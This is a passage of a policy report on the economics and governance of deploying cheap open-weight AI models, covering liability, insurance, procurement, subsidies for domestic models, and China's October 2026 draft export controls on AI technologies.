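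Whether a deployer chooses a model carefully depends on who bears the loss if it fails. If a coding model writes software that doesn't run, the deployer's engineers have to fix it, so the company has a strong reason to pay for a better model. If a customer service model gives one guest's address to another, the first guest suffers most of the harm. The developer of a free model usually bears none of the loss. CEPA, a Washington think tank, explains that the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, requires users to accept a disclaimer of warranty.

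Suppose a company handles 80,000 customer exchanges a day, each with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. At list prices, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $1,920 a day and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, off-peak, about $28. Suppose also that the cheaper model gives one more bad answer per thousand, or 80 a day. That difference is invented, since nobody has measured it. The saving for each extra bad answer is:

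($1,920 − $28) / 80 ≈ $24

If each bad answer costs the company $10 and its customers $100, the company gains by using the cheap model. It saves about $1,890 a day and loses $800 to bad answers, while its customers lose $8,000. If it had to compensate them in full, it would lose money by using the cheap model.

The price gap matters as much as the harm. OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $480 a day. If it were as accurate as Fable, choosing DeepSeek instead would save less than $6 per extra bad answer. The company itself would lose $10 on each of those answers, so it would choose the American model without any new law.

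### What liability and insurance would change

Courts can make a deployer pay for what its model does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The damages were only about C$650, and most people wouldn't go to a tribunal over that amount, so liability for many small losses is weaker in practice than in the calculation above.

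The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can still be liable if the software is defective. This gives European deployers a good reason to test free models before using them. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and destroyed personal data, but not a privacy breach by itself, so the guest with the leaked address would have to rely on data protection law.

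Liability works only if the victim can trace the harm. The South Korean bank customers whose data an attacker stole couldn't have sued the supplier of the attacker's model without knowing who it was. Very strict liability would also be hard on a small firm that had tested its model sensibly but missed a planted trigger.

Insurers could reward testing by charging more to cover untested models. But to set a fair price, they need a history of losses, and nobody has collected one for individual models. Some insurers would rather not cover the risk at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A deployer with such an exclusion has to pay those claims itself, which should make it more careful if it has assets to lose.

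### Test scores and government contracts

A published test score is most likely to change a deployer's choice when it reveals a fault that would hurt the deployer but is hard for it to notice. Weak resistance to hijacking is a good example, because a company may not discover it until an attacker uses it. A score would do much less to prevent harm to other people, just as a hospital can ignore a reliability rating if shortages cost it nothing.

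The score also has to be precise enough to detect small differences in failure rates. A tester would need about 23,500 graded answers from each model to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% by the usual statistical standards. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would usually miss this difference, which costs customers $8,000 a day in the invented example.

The government could act as the large, careful buyer that drug reformers want hospitals to be. So far, its purchasing rules have mostly concerned where a model comes from. In an April 2025 memo, the White House told agencies to use American AI products as much as they could, and the DHS order bars DeepSeek. Neither rewards a company for testing its model well.

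Wosińska's idea of paying for delivery to specification would suit hosting contracts. An agency could sign a long contract with a host and pay a bonus for each month in which checks showed that the service still matched the tested model. Such statistical checks have cost less than a dollar each, so the agency could run them often. A modest bonus could easily decide which host an agency picks for the same model, but it wouldn't persuade a private company to replace DeepSeek with an American flagship that costs dozens of times as much per token. The contract would also reward only what the checks measured, so a host could earn every bonus while serving a faulty model, as long as it matched the one tested.

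### Public money for domestic open-weight models

A percentage tariff would achieve nothing on models that are free to download. Subsidising domestic models is a more realistic option. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority.

Public funding has been small so far. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a five-year project at the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. The European project OpenEuroLLM began that year with a budget of €37.4 million. South Korea announced 530 billion won, about $390 million, for five groups building national models. Private investors can spend much more. State of AI's *Open models geopolitics* reports that Reflection AI, an American company that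 wants to compete with DeepSeek, raised $2 billion in October 2025, about 13 times the total for the Allen Institute project.

Subsidies make more sense for AI models than for drugs in one respect. A subsidised factory has to make every pill, usually at a higher cost than its foreign rivals, whereas a developer can distribute a finished model to any number of users at almost no cost. But models go out of date quickly, so a government that paid for one good release would soon have to pay for another.

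The government would have the power to inspect a domestic developer's laboratory, and could require the developer, as a condition of its grant, to keep records of the training data and saved copies of the weights. An overseer can't get this evidence from a Chinese developer. Access to it is a stronger reason for public funding than national pride, but it depends on the government writing those conditions into the grant. A domestic model still isn't necessarily safer, since its developer can be careless and its users can remove the safeguards.

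A model presented as national may also be built on a foreign one. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of these disclose their method. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both. More than half of those 40 therefore rely at least partly on somebody else's weights, just as an Indian pill may contain Chinese chemicals.

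Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect developers from some liability if they meet set conditions. This would cost the government less than a subsidy and could encourage more American releases, but if the conditions are weak, developers would also have less reason to test their models.

### China's proposed export controls

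On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). Technology that developers have already published in open-source releases or papers is exempt. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, stating the recipient, destination and intended use.

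*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by Xie and Huang (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a Chinese plan to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with it. New open-source releases would get almost immediate approval. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but providing access through a website, app or programming interface would not. Developers using their own overseas cloud could get the easier approval.

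The draft is backwards for a security-conscious importer. It adds a step for the kind of copy that a customer can keep and test, but no new obstacle for a service that may send data to China and that the developer can change or shut off at any time.

The immediate effect seems small. A social media account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said companies could continue selling "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

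The longer term is less certain. CNAS, an American security think tank, described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026). CNAS also notes that officials discussed curbs on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, and that the options included barring public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect free release of basic models, a security review for the most advanced, and domestic use only for the most sensitive, which fits the October draft fairly well. Importers should probably expect to keep getting cheap, ordinary models but not count on getting China's best.

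### What a user keeps and what it loses

A drug supply runs out because patients use it up. According to ITIF, China controls the starting materials for 94% of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. If China stopped exporting them, American pharmacies would eventually run out of the drug, even if every factory in India stayed open. Running an AI model doesn't use up its weights, so a company with a copy can keep using it as long as it has enough computers and compatible software.

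The user would lose access to new versions. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in spring 2026. If American models kept improving at the same rate, a company stuck with V4 Pro would be about 20 months behind a year later. The company would also have to deal with newly discovered faults itself, by retraining the model or adding filters. A company that rents the model from a host could lose even the old version, because the host may drop it once most customers have moved on.

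Licence terms can change in a similar way. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separately, and Meta's Llama licences have required the same since 2023 of companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users. A developer can put new terms on its next model, but it usually can't impose them on a copy that somebody already holds under a permissive licence.

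CEPA worries about vaguer terms. One Tencent licence forbids uses that disrespect "the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions", and CEPA says disputes would go to Chinese courts. It suggests the clause could cover a model's answers about Taiwan or the Cultural Revolution, which is possible, but it gives no example of a developer enforcing the clause that way. A company can avoid the problem by choosing a model with a simpler licence.

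Customers who use free weights can also come to depend on the paid products around them. Lawfare compares this to Ethiopia's telephone network, where the government gave so much of the work to one Chinese supplier that it later had to split a contract between two suppliers to regain its bargaining power. An AI deployer can prepare more cheaply by testing a second model, preferably from another country, and keeping its software compatible with both, similar to the backup agreement in the Senate proposal. This preparation would matter most for a component like the one DoorDash said could take six months to replace, and hardly at all for models the company could change almost immediately.
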